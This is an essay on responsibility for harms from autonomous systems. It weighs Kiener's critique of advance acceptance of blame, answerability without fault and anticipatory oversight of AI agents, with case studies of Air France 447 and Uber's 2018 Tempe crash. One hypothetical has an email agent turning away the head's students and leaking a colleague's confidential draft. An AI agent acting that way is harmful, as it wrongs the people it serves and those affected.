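The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that signing for a weapon in advance can't make a commander responsible in the way Champagne and Tonkens want. His first objection is about blame. Suppose a weapon kills prisoners even though the commander who signed for it studied the tests, set sensible limits and had good reason to send it out. Champagne and Tonkens designed the blank check for this kind of case. But Kiener argues that, on each of the main theories of blame, blaming someone means finding fault with her. If blame is a negative moral judgement, the judgement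 is false when she has done nothing wrong. If it is an emotion such as resentment, the resentment is misplaced. If it is a change in how we relate to her, we have no reason to make the change. She can't put herself at fault by signing, just as people can't make themselves fit to be hated by announcing that they are hateful.

If she was careless, we can blame her, but we could have done so even if she had never signed anything. So the signature makes no difference to whether we can blame her in either case. Kiener says the same about criminal punishment.

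Champagne and Tonkens could reply that signing was itself the fault, since only a reckless person would vouch for a machine that nobody can predict. That will sometimes be true, but her fault then is allowing the weapon to be deployed, and she would have been just as reckless if she had allowed it without signing.

They might instead appeal to strict liability, which Kiener's second dilemma is meant to rule out. Strict liability usually covers minor regulatory offences, carries little stigma, and places the cost of a dangerous activity on those who profit from it. None of this fits the commander, because killing prisoners is a war crime, a conviction would disgrace her for life, and the weapon mostly benefits her country and its soldiers. Kiener thinks these objections all arise because strict liability puts a heavy burden on people who have no real control over whether they will have to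 carry it.

Consent appears to restore some control, because the commander could have turned the post down. But she makes that choice once, before she can know what the machines will do. After that, she is in the same position as anyone else under strict liability. The army could treat her more fairly by giving her the discretion to decline responsibility for particular missions, but Kiener says it would then be a matter of chance whether anybody is responsible, which would reopen the responsibility gap.

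The first dilemma is very hard to escape. The second is weaker, because Champagne and Tonkens also say that an army should not deploy the weapon unless someone signs for it. If the army applied that rule to every mission, a commander could prevent the weapon's use by declining to sign, and no responsibility gap would arise. If she signed, she still would not know which harm she was accepting responsibility for, but that is true of most people who knowingly take a risk.

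This reply works only if the officer's refusal grounds the machine. A general can ensure that it does. But if Ruth, the warehouse packer, refuses to sign for the matching system, her supervisor gives the night shift to someone else and the robot goes on packing. Accepting responsibility in advance therefore makes most sense for people who, like an adopter, can keep the machine switched off, and we can already judge those people on how they use that power.

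### Patients, lecturers and captains

Champagne and Tonkens say that people already take on responsibility by agreement, and cite informed consent in medical research as an example. Suppose a patient is told that one operation in a thousand leaves the hand numb, and he agrees to go ahead. If the surgeon operates properly and his hand goes numb anyway, he can't complain that she wronged him, but he isn't to blame for the injury. He has given up a claim over an injury to himself, whereas the general would be accepting guilt for injuries to other people, who have agreed to nothing.

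Kiener thinks they also rely on the way people acquire duties with a job. A new lecturer acquires a duty to mark essays, and if she doesn't do it, her students can blame her for her own failure. But her contract does not make it her fault if the university's software loses the marks.

The captain of a ship is a better example. Champagne and Tonkens say that the terms of a captain's post let us blame her for what her officers do, even when no clear causal chain links her to it. The US Navy comes closest to having such a rule. Its regulations make a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute", and she keeps all of it when she delegates a task. Pyle (2019), a Navy lawyer, examines how this works in practice in *The Culture of Command*, using the case of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald.

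In the early hours of 17 June 2017, the destroyer Fitzgerald was crossing shipping lanes near Japan. Three vessels were approaching, and international rules required it to keep clear of all of them. The captain had gone to bed and left two officers in charge. They discussed one of the ships, the ACX Crystal, and decided to hold their course, partly because they had misidentified the ship. They saw the danger about a minute before the collision, which killed seven sailors. Investigators found that the senior of the two, the officer of the deck, had failed to manoeuvre, sound the danger signal or radio the other ship. The officer also never called the captain, which Navy procedure required.

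The Navy removed the captain from command and brought court-martial charges against him, which it later dropped for reasons unrelated to their merits. It also removed commanders at three levels above him.

Prosecutors accused the captain of failures of his own, such as not overseeing the watch adequately and not approving an adequate watchbill, the list of who stands watch and when. This suggests that the Navy was not simply holding him to an advance acceptance of responsibility for whatever happened aboard. Pyle reports that the Navy has had little success with such prosecutions, and that the courts want more than proof of a bad result. In an Army case, a lower court convicted the senior passenger after negligent driving killed six soldiers. A review board overturned the conviction, holding that a commander must actually know that a subordinate is being criminally negligent.

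So even in the service with the strictest tradition, agreeing to command is not enough for a conviction. Prosecutors have to find a fault, as one would expect from Kiener's first dilemma. But captains do accept, with the post, a duty to account for everything that happens on the ship. Pyle quotes the journalist Vermont Royster, who admired this tradition and noted that such an accounting "can absolve as well as condemn".

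Captains also accept that they may lose command of the ship. This is a severe burden because it usually ends a career, and the Navy imposes it without a trial. The best defence is that the Navy has to decide whom to trust with several hundred lives, and it can lose confidence in a captain without thinking him guilty of anything. After seven deaths, though, hardly anyone will see the difference between losing confidence in the captain and finding him guilty, least of all the captain. The Navy's case is stronger because captains have many chances to prevent a collision before they go to bed. They train their officers, decide who stands watch, and can stay on the bridge in crowded water. But, as Pyle says, the ship and the staffs above it were carrying out orders that their leaders had often protested against, which weakens the Navy's case.

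Pyle then changes the story so that the captain, as regulations allow, leaves an automated system steering, and the system misidentifies the Crystal and holds its course. She thinks his responsibility should be the same, because a programmed machine is more predictable than a young officer who may be tired or ignore the rules. But predictability doesn't help a captain who doesn't know how the machine behaves. He can question an officer, watch her work and take her off the rota if she worries him, but he may have no way to retrain the steering system, as Pyle acknowledges when she describes the critics' case.

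She does allow that a commander may be less responsible, or share the responsibility, if someone higher up ordered the use of the machine against the commander's advice. Most overseers never get to give advice, and it would be odd to hold them more responsible for that reason than an officer whose superiors asked for advice and ignored it.

### Taking on a duty to answer

Kiener would keep the idea that people can take responsibility, but he thinks that declaring it can make them answerable, not blameworthy. They take on a duty to explain to the victims what happened, and often also to apologise, ask how they are doing and help stop it from happening again. He compares this to promising. If I promise to help you move house, I owe you something I didn't owe you before, and you can hold me to it or let me off. Victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation rather than receiving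 one as a favour.

Unlike a blank check, this kind of declaration can come after the harm. Only people who had some part in making or using the system can make it. If a stranger took responsibility for a drone strike, the victims' families might well feel insulted, and might suspect an attempt to divert attention from someone else. Kiener thinks an employer may make the declaration a condition of certain posts, because the burden is so much lighter than punishment. He admits that where it stays voluntary, there is no guarantee anyone will come forward.

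In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extend the blank check from weapons to all robots and now call what the signer accepts "moral answerability". But they still recommend the blank check as a better way of assigning blame, so Kiener's first dilemma remains. The extension also weakens the bargain, because a general gets prestige in return for the risk, while someone watching warehouse robots would get at most her usual wages.

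### The lorry driver

Some people may owe an answer without having volunteered to give one. Kiener argues for this in *AI and Responsibility*, using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, a sorrow that includes the wish that one's own actions had not led to what happened. Witnesses may be as upset as the driver, but they can't feel agent-regret about the accident.

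Kiener focuses more on what the driver owes than on what he feels. If the driver told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would treat them with contempt. They are entitled to hear from him what he did and why, and that he took care. The answer can be very short, perhaps only that he did his best and it was not enough. Even if the parents already know from the police that he was not at fault, Kiener thinks they may still ask to hear it from him.

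Kiener borrows from the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why the duty survives without fault. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and doesn't manage it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least saying sorry. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting people. He did all that the duty required and hit someone anyway, and the next best thing he can do is answer for it. Kiener turns this into a general rule that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't depend on fault.

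Another driver, just as careful, gets home that evening without incident and, only through luck, owes nobody an explanation. Philosophers call it moral luck when something outside a person's control affects how we should judge that person, and many find the idea disturbing. Kiener's rule makes it easier to accept, because neither driver deserves any blame and luck determines only which of them has to face the parents. That seems about right, as long as nobody uses the meeting to punish him.

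When an AI system does harm, many people meet Kiener's two conditions. If a self-driving car kills someone, they may include the engineers, the testers, the designers of the warning display, the regulators, the executives and the person who was supposed to be monitoring the car. In his view each of them is fully answerable, since one person's part in a death doesn't excuse another's. But nobody has the time to question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust, as when a company sends only its overseer to face the family.

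Under this rule, some overseers are also answerable when others are not. Ruth contributed to the patient's injury by approving the vial, and it was her job to check, so she owes the family an answer even if she could not have done better. The rule doesn't cover the conscript with the dead stop switch, because he did not start the fire and nothing he did or failed to do affected it. There could be other grounds for answerability, since Kiener sets aside the problem of omissions and offers his rule as only one sufficient ground. The conscript can still tell investigators what he saw, but as a witness, whom Kiener distinguishes from someone who has to justify her own conduct.

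### An earlier chance to take care

The philosopher David Shoemaker doubts that people can owe an answer for something they could not have foreseen. He holds that a person is answerable only for what reflects her judgement, and if the lorry driver has no reason to drive differently in future, he has nothing to answer for. He adds that a person must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, and in an unforeseeable accident she has none.

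Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply to him in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a paper on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In their main example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, dozens of times an hour. She would gain nothing from the agent if she had to check every step, so she does most of her overseeing beforehand. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may not do, what it should weigh when the rules give no clear answer, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reviews what it did and revises the instructions. She may find, for instance, that it had a good reason for every meeting it declined, but that most of the people it turned away that week were her own students.

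Suppose her instructions are good and she reviews the agent's work regularly, but one day it exposes a colleague's confidential draft in a way that nothing in its record had suggested. Baum and colleagues grant Shoemaker that the officer had no opportunity to prevent the leak as it happened. But she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaking. So she owes her colleague an answer, and a good one will clear her of blame. If she wrote the instructions carelessly or never looked at the results, she may be to blame. If the software failed to follow adequate instructions, the company that supplied it has to answer too.

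This makes a person's responsibility depend on something she could do. That fits the head of the group, who decided to use the agent, wrote its instructions and could have switched it off. Baum and colleagues count the decision whether to deploy as part of the overseer's job, and say that she should wait if nobody can properly oversee the system. They mention that an employer's rules may limit what she can write, but they don't discuss an overseer who had no say in the system, so any conclusion about her is an inference from their argument.

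Suppose the university buys the agent and its IT department writes the instructions. The department tells an assistant to watch the outgoing mail and press "stop" if anything looks wrong. She can't edit the instructions, and most messages are sent before she can read them. A draft leaks, and she had no opportunity to prevent it, either at the time or earlier. If the head of the group is answerable because of an earlier opportunity, then the assistant is not answerable on that ground, and the people who set up the arrangement are.

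The university might object that the assistant's job description required her to guard against leaks. Baum and colleagues say that anyone with a duty to guard against a harm also has an earlier opportunity to take precautions, so the university could argue that she must have had one. It makes more sense to conclude that the job description gave her no genuine duty to guard against leaks, because she had no means of doing so. Baum and colleagues also insist that an overseer must really be able to oversee the system, and that an official assignment does not give her that ability.

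Few overseers are as helpless as that. The assistant could have told the department that the mail was going out faster than she could read it. Ruth could have told her supervisor that two strengths of the same drug looked almost identical on the screen. It is fair to ask whether they spoke up and, if they didn't, whether they had reason to think anyone would listen. If the assistant did complain and the university left the agent running, she has met her responsibility, and the university has to explain why it ignored her.

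## The pilots of Air France Flight 447

In 2008 and 2009, before Flight 447 crashed, Air France crews reported repeated incidents in which ice crystals at high altitude blocked the Pitot probes, the external tubes that measure an aircraft's airspeed. The Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), found that the airline had done too little with these reports. On 1 June 2009 ice blocked the probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris as Flight 447. Its pilots put it into a stall that they never recognised, and all 228 people on board died.

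For most of a flight like this one, the autopilot flies and the pilots watch it, ready to take over. The three men on Flight 447 had not designed the aircraft, bought it or decided what the airline would train them to do. But they were licensed professionals in charge of the aircraft, and they made grave mistakes. They are therefore harder to excuse than Ruth, the warehouse packer, or the conscript whose stop switch did not work.

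### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The BEA, the French bureau that investigates civil aviation accidents, published its final report in July 2012, after search teams had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, went to rest at about two in the morning by the recorders' clock. The copilot he left at the controls was 32 and had fewer than 3,000 hours. The other copilot, who was monitoring the instruments, had more than twice as many hours overall and over five times as many on that type of aircraft.

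At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The probes were giving inconsistent speeds, and without reliable speeds the computers also turned off the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The flying copilot said he had the controls and raised the nose. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speeds, and then told him several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing.

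The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds. At 2:10:51 the stall warning, which had sounded briefly at the start, began to sound continuously. The copilot who was flying increased the thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above its cruising altitude, and then fell. The warning sounded for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it.

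The captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning stopped around then, although the stall was getting worse. The recordings end at 2:14:28.

### The crew's errors and their causes

The crew had a procedure for losing the speed readings, which relied on setting the nose angle and the thrust. The flying copilot had practiced it in a simulator less than four months earlier, and the monitoring copilot had done so in December. Neither called for the procedure. The BEA describes the monitoring copilot's instructions to the flying copilot as imprecise but good enough to deal with the situation in the short term. When the monitoring copilot took over the controls at 2:11:37, the flying copilot took them back almost at once without saying so. The captain had left the cockpit without giving instructions for crossing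 a belt of storms or clearly naming who was in charge.

The aircraft made these errors easier to commit. The pilots got no message that its computers had detected conflicting speed readings. The stall warning was a sound with no matching symbol on the displays, and no instrument showed the angle at which the wings met the air. A pair of green bars that guide the pilot in pointing the nose disappeared and reappeared several times, and may have led the crew to think their inputs were right.

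The warning was also badly designed for a stall this deep, because pilots who took it as a guide would do the opposite of what could save the aircraft. If the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the wing-angle reading as invalid, which stopped the warning. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it made the reading valid again and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions the flying copilot apparently reacted to the renewed warning by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

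Neither copilot had practised flying by hand or using the lost-speed procedure at high altitude. Some of their training material misleadingly said that buffet, a shaking of the aircraft, could mean they were flying too fast as well as too slowly. On an A330, buffet occurs only near a stall.

In earlier incidents, crews who lost their speed readings had also often failed to apply the procedure, and had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. The BEA therefore thought that other crews might well ignore the first warning, as Flight 447's crew did. It is hard to blame a pilot for a lapse that is normal among people with his training. But the earlier crews had not strayed far from their flight paths, whereas on Flight 447 a pilot pulled the nose up sharply and kept doing so while a colleague told him to go down.

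The case against the crew is strongest for the first minute and a half, because they had the clues they needed to hold the aircraft steady and the long warning was accurate. After the warning stopped, they were more like the guard with the dead switch. The captain may have returned too late to do anything. The BEA thought the aircraft was doubtless beyond recovery by then, although experts cited by the Cour d'appel de Paris believed it could still have recovered at 35,000 feet, roughly its altitude when he came back.

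Even in that first period, the flying copilot's failure looks like one of skill, not of concern for his passengers. On Scanlon's account, blame depends on whether a person gave other people's claims due attention, so there is little reason to blame a frightened man who was trying to save everyone on board. A professional can still be at fault for letting his skills lapse, but an airline pilot cannot book an A330 simulator whenever he likes, and Air France decided what he practised in one.

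### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses Flight 447 as one of her two main cases. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation instead, because the operator takes the blame. Organisations sometimes intend this, but it can also happen without anyone planning it.

She argues that in aviation, control moved to the automation while responsibility stayed with the pilot. The A320 was the first airliner to put computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, and in 1986 an American newspaper quoted an expert who praised it as smart enough to protect everyone on board from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Yet American regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld that rule. Certification also tends to put responsibility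 on the pilot, because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the equipment has not failed by that standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's.

Elish and Tim Hwang had already studied the history of autopilot lawsuits in a 2015 paper, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* As Elish summarises that history, automation took over more of the flying, but responsibility did not shift with control. "Pilot error" remained a catch-all explanation for crashes, and in practice "human error" meant the operator's mistakes and seldom a designer's.

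Elish's other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but it too said that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects that this story left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had skimped on maintenance and tolerated a clogged pipe for weeks.

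News coverage of Flight 447 followed a similar pattern. Elish quotes a CNN story that said the pilots did not know how to react, and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing of the probes and had begun replacing them. Air France had received its first modified aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash, but the one that crashed still had the old probes.

Two accidents cannot show how often this happens, and Elish gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly. The press blamed the computer. She suggests this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and partly because the technicians could not see the malfunction. Her evidence concerns public perceptions, mainly in the United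 States, not court decisions. Experiments are needed to determine whether people in general blame the nearest human too much.

### When blaming the nearest person is unfair

Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone combines a description with a moral judgement. She observes that people tend to blame the nearest human, but she also defines the concept as a case where they may "misattribute" responsibility, which implies that the blame is misplaced. The observation alone does not establish that, because the nearest human sometimes deserves the blame, as a drunk pilot who flies into a hill does.

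The blame is unfair if the operator was not at fault, or was less at fault than people say. Showing this takes evidence about what he could control and know, and about whether he had a fair opportunity to avoid the harm. The evidence is mixed for the crew of Flight 447. Elish says that they had enough information to react, but that the system left them in many ways unable to act on it properly.

A different complaint is that other people were also at fault and escaped blame. This can be justified even if the pilot made every mistake he is accused of. He would still be at fault, but he would be carrying blame that others should share, and the victims' families would have an incomplete answer. The evidence for this complaint about Flight 447 is much better, because other people designed the warning and decided what the training covered.

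### Command of the flight

A defender of Airbus and Air France could reply that airlines keep pilots to handle rare failures like this one. The autopilot can manage a calm flight at 35,000 feet, so it is hard to say what pilots are responsible for if not these failures. Pilots get years of training, a good job and authority over the flight so that someone competent is there when the automation fails, and passengers board on that understanding. The pilots of Flight 447 accepted this role voluntarily.

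This is a good argument that the pilots had a duty to cope and would have owed an explanation if they had lived. But it justifies blaming them only if the job left them able to cope. Elish cites decades of research showing that people lose skills when automation takes over, that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute. The two copilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses of this kind. An employer who has someone watch a machine for years, and neglects the training that would keep his skills fresh, cannot complain that he has lost them.

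A captain's authority over a flight partly makes up for having no say in the design or purchase of the aircraft, because it gives him ways to avoid danger that Ruth never had. He can refuse to take off, choose another route or put off his rest until the storms are behind him. Several other crews near Flight 447 that night changed course to avoid the clouds, while this crew turned only 12 degrees. It is fair to ask why the captain did not give clearer instructions before he left to rest.

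A captain could refuse an aircraft only for dangers he knew about. To refuse one because of its probes, he would have to know how often such probes iced over and how badly crews had coped, and Airbus and Air France were far better placed to know that. No captain could change how the stall warning worked. The pilot who made the worst errors also had little authority. The captain had only implicitly left him in charge, over a far more experienced colleague, and the regulations required no special training for a crew of two copilots.

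A pilot's authority makes him responsible for the decisions it lets him make, but not for decisions that Airbus or the airline made years earlier.

### What the French courts decided

The pilots died with their passengers, so nobody could prosecute them. Blaming them could still damage their reputations and help Airbus and Air France, because the French courts had to decide whether the crew's mistakes relieved the companies of criminal responsibility for the 228 deaths.

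Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in August 2019, according to the dates published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). Another chamber reversed that decision in 2021 and sent both companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted them but held them liable in civil law. It found that they had been careless and negligent, but that nobody had proved with certainty that their failings caused the crash, as Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports. The prosecution had asked for the acquittal, but appealed against it ten days later.

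The appeal trial ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025. This time the prosecutors asked for convictions. Both companies denied any crime, and Airbus again pointed to the pilots' bad choices. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court found both companies guilty and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) equates each fine to a few minutes of the company's revenue.

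The court faulted Airbus on four points. The company had not programmed a message to explain the failure in its first seconds, had not introduced a new stall-recovery procedure in time, had rated the failure "major" when a "hazardous" rating would have let the authorities ground the aircraft, and had been slow to inform airlines. The court faulted Air France for inadequate training and poor handling of the crews' reports. The precautions the companies failed to take resemble those that Scanlon's officials owed the townspeople, and only the companies could have taken them.

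The two courts disagreed mainly about causation. The presiding appeal judge, Sylvie Madec, said the trial court had overlooked that the pilots' actions were part of a chain of events. As Boursorama explains, French case law allows a conviction for any fault that contributed to a death. Airbus knew of 20 high-altitude icing incidents before the crash, so it can't treat the Flight 447 crew's struggle as an unrelated event.

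This seems right, and it does not require the pilots to be blameless. Madec nevertheless said that they had gone to the limit of their abilities and that nothing could be held against them. Swissinfo's *Airbus et Air France condamnés en appel pour le crash du Rio-Paris* quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Yet the court did not rule out piloting errors, and the BEA found several. The best reading is that the pilots made errors but were not to blame for them, because the companies had not equipped them to do better. That is convincing about the stall warning, but less so about the captain's departure or the copilot's silence as he took back the controls, which had more to do with ordinary teamwork than with icing.

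Both companies have appealed to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such appeals, which will review points of law, not what happened in the cockpit. Airbus (2026) objects that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the prosecution's earlier position.

### The human in the loop

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations adopting AI are repeating this pattern (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy). The paper compares AI with older disasters and lists the lessons that AI developers have not learned. One of these, called "kick the can", concerns designers who leave difficult decisions to operators so that the designers can later blame failures on misuse. Early factory owners and machine makers similarly blamed workers for injuries. Safety engineers eventually responded by designing machines that would not run unless the worker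 had taken the necessary precaution.

The pilots' counterpart today is the overseer known as the "human in the loop". Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not have. The hospital blames the nurse who failed to catch the error, because catching errors has become her job. Kroll and colleagues think blaming her lets the hospital avoid asking whether the chatbot was suitable, and that the hospital has left her to adapt it to her work without the information she needs to judge its risks. They see the same pattern in the prosecution of the safety driver in Uber's fatal self-driving crash.

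They support this with accidents and examples, but do not measure how often hospitals or other adopters treat their staff this way. A human check can also be useful. A nurse with time to look up each drug and the power to reject the chatbot's advice may prevent serious harm, and it would be fair to blame her if she didn't bother to look. The objection applies when an adopter relies on her as a safeguard without giving her the time or the power to be one.

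Kroll and colleagues also cite Flight 447, and say the pilots were blamed as the primary cause of the crash. The appeal court has since put the blame on Air France and Airbus, but that took 17 years, a deep-sea search for the recorders and two trials. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* quotes a lawyer for the families who says the judgment is more than 400 pages long. If one patient is harmed on an ordinary ward, the nurse is unlikely to get such a thorough investigation, and the hospital that bought the chatbot will probably run the inquiry.

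## The test driver in Uber's fatal self-driving crash

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she was looking down. She had not chosen the software or decided how many people should watch it. But unlike the pilots of Flight 447, she had no confusing instruments to interpret and only had to look up and brake. She also survived, and prosecutors charged her but not her employer.

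### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
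|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
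| 1.2 | Registers a bicycle directly in its path; holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as something stationary or driving along the next lane while she walked steadily towards the car's lane. Uber knew that people crossed this way, since it used motorised dummies to train its test drivers to watch for them.

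The car delayed braking because Uber was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the software waited a second for the danger to pass or the driver to act. It did not warn her when the wait began. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

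The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had it switched off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

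Uber had also halved the number of people watching in each car. When Vasquez joined in June 2017, each test car carried a driver and a colleague who noted unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars, and installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people.

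The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's lax oversight. When Uber began testing in the state, Arizona's only rule on operating such cars was that someone had to direct the car if necessary, so the state was relying on the overseer too. The NTSB does not assign blame, and the last person to fail in a chain of causes is not always the one most at fault.

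### The two phones

While the car was moving on public roads that night, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

The police and the NTSB believed the test driver was watching television. A streaming service's records showed that her account had played a programme throughout the trip, and a camera had filmed her putting a phone in the console before she left the garage. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet. The tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

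In *Demand For Dismissal*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), argued that the police had confused her two phones. They said the phone by her knee, in a black case, was her work phone, and her personal phone, in a gold case, was on the passenger seat playing *The Voice*. They said she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed, and was looking at work messages that Uber required her to monitor. This doesn't match what she had told the NTSB about where the phones were. The prosecutors did not rebut the lawyers' account in detail, and replied that she could present it at trial. There was no trial, so no jury decided whether the police or her lawyers were right about the phones.

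If the driver was watching television, she broke a safety rule for her own entertainment. If she was reading work messages, Uber had told her to watch the road but also given her a reason to look away, and much of the fault for the distraction lies with whoever gave those instructions. Looking down for 26.5 seconds would still be hard to defend. Uber told its drivers to pull over or finish the route before reporting why they had taken control, and she could have waited until then to read a long message.

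### A charge for one of them

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 Yavapai County's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in the letter. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver should have seen.

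In *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, Wamsley quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith warning against reading the letter as an exoneration. Herzberg's family had settled with Uber soon after the crash.

In September 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty, and the court released her with an ankle monitor, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020). Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of Driverless Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety advocates objected to a prosecution that left out her employer, the carmaker and the designers of the road.

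On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that a crash was inevitable with only one person in the car. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

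### Why watching is hard

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty with that job in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, and then ask a person to monitor the automation. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens.

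Later research found automation complacency in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in simulated industrial plants. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not eliminate it. People are also worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable machine can make its overseer less attentive. The NTSB had also found that drivers relied too heavily on the automation in partly automated cars that crashed in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

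Vasquez had completed the route in self-driving mode 73 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said she looked at a phone 23 times in three minutes because those trips had made her complacent.

This explains a good deal, but the half-hour limit explains less than it seems to, because Vasquez put the phone in the console before the drive began, and the 26.5-second look came only about a quarter of an hour after the car reached a public road. Drivers have more control over whether they leave a phone in a bag than over whether they stay alert, so research on vigilance would be a better excuse for a driver who kept her eyes on the road but failed to register what was in front of her.

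The NTSB stressed how badly people supervise automation, then agreed with the police that Vasquez caused the crash. The human factors website Visual Expert argues that this is a contradiction, but the two findings are compatible, because a lapse can cause a crash even if many people in the same job would have had the same lapse. They would conflict only if the NTSB had also said that she deserved most of the blame.

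### Tracing the crash to the phone

When Vasquez looked up, she had about one second left and could no longer avoid the collision. If we judged her only on that second, she would be as blameless as the guard whose stop switch didn't work. Tracing lets her critics point to her earlier choices to look down and to put a phone where she could see it.

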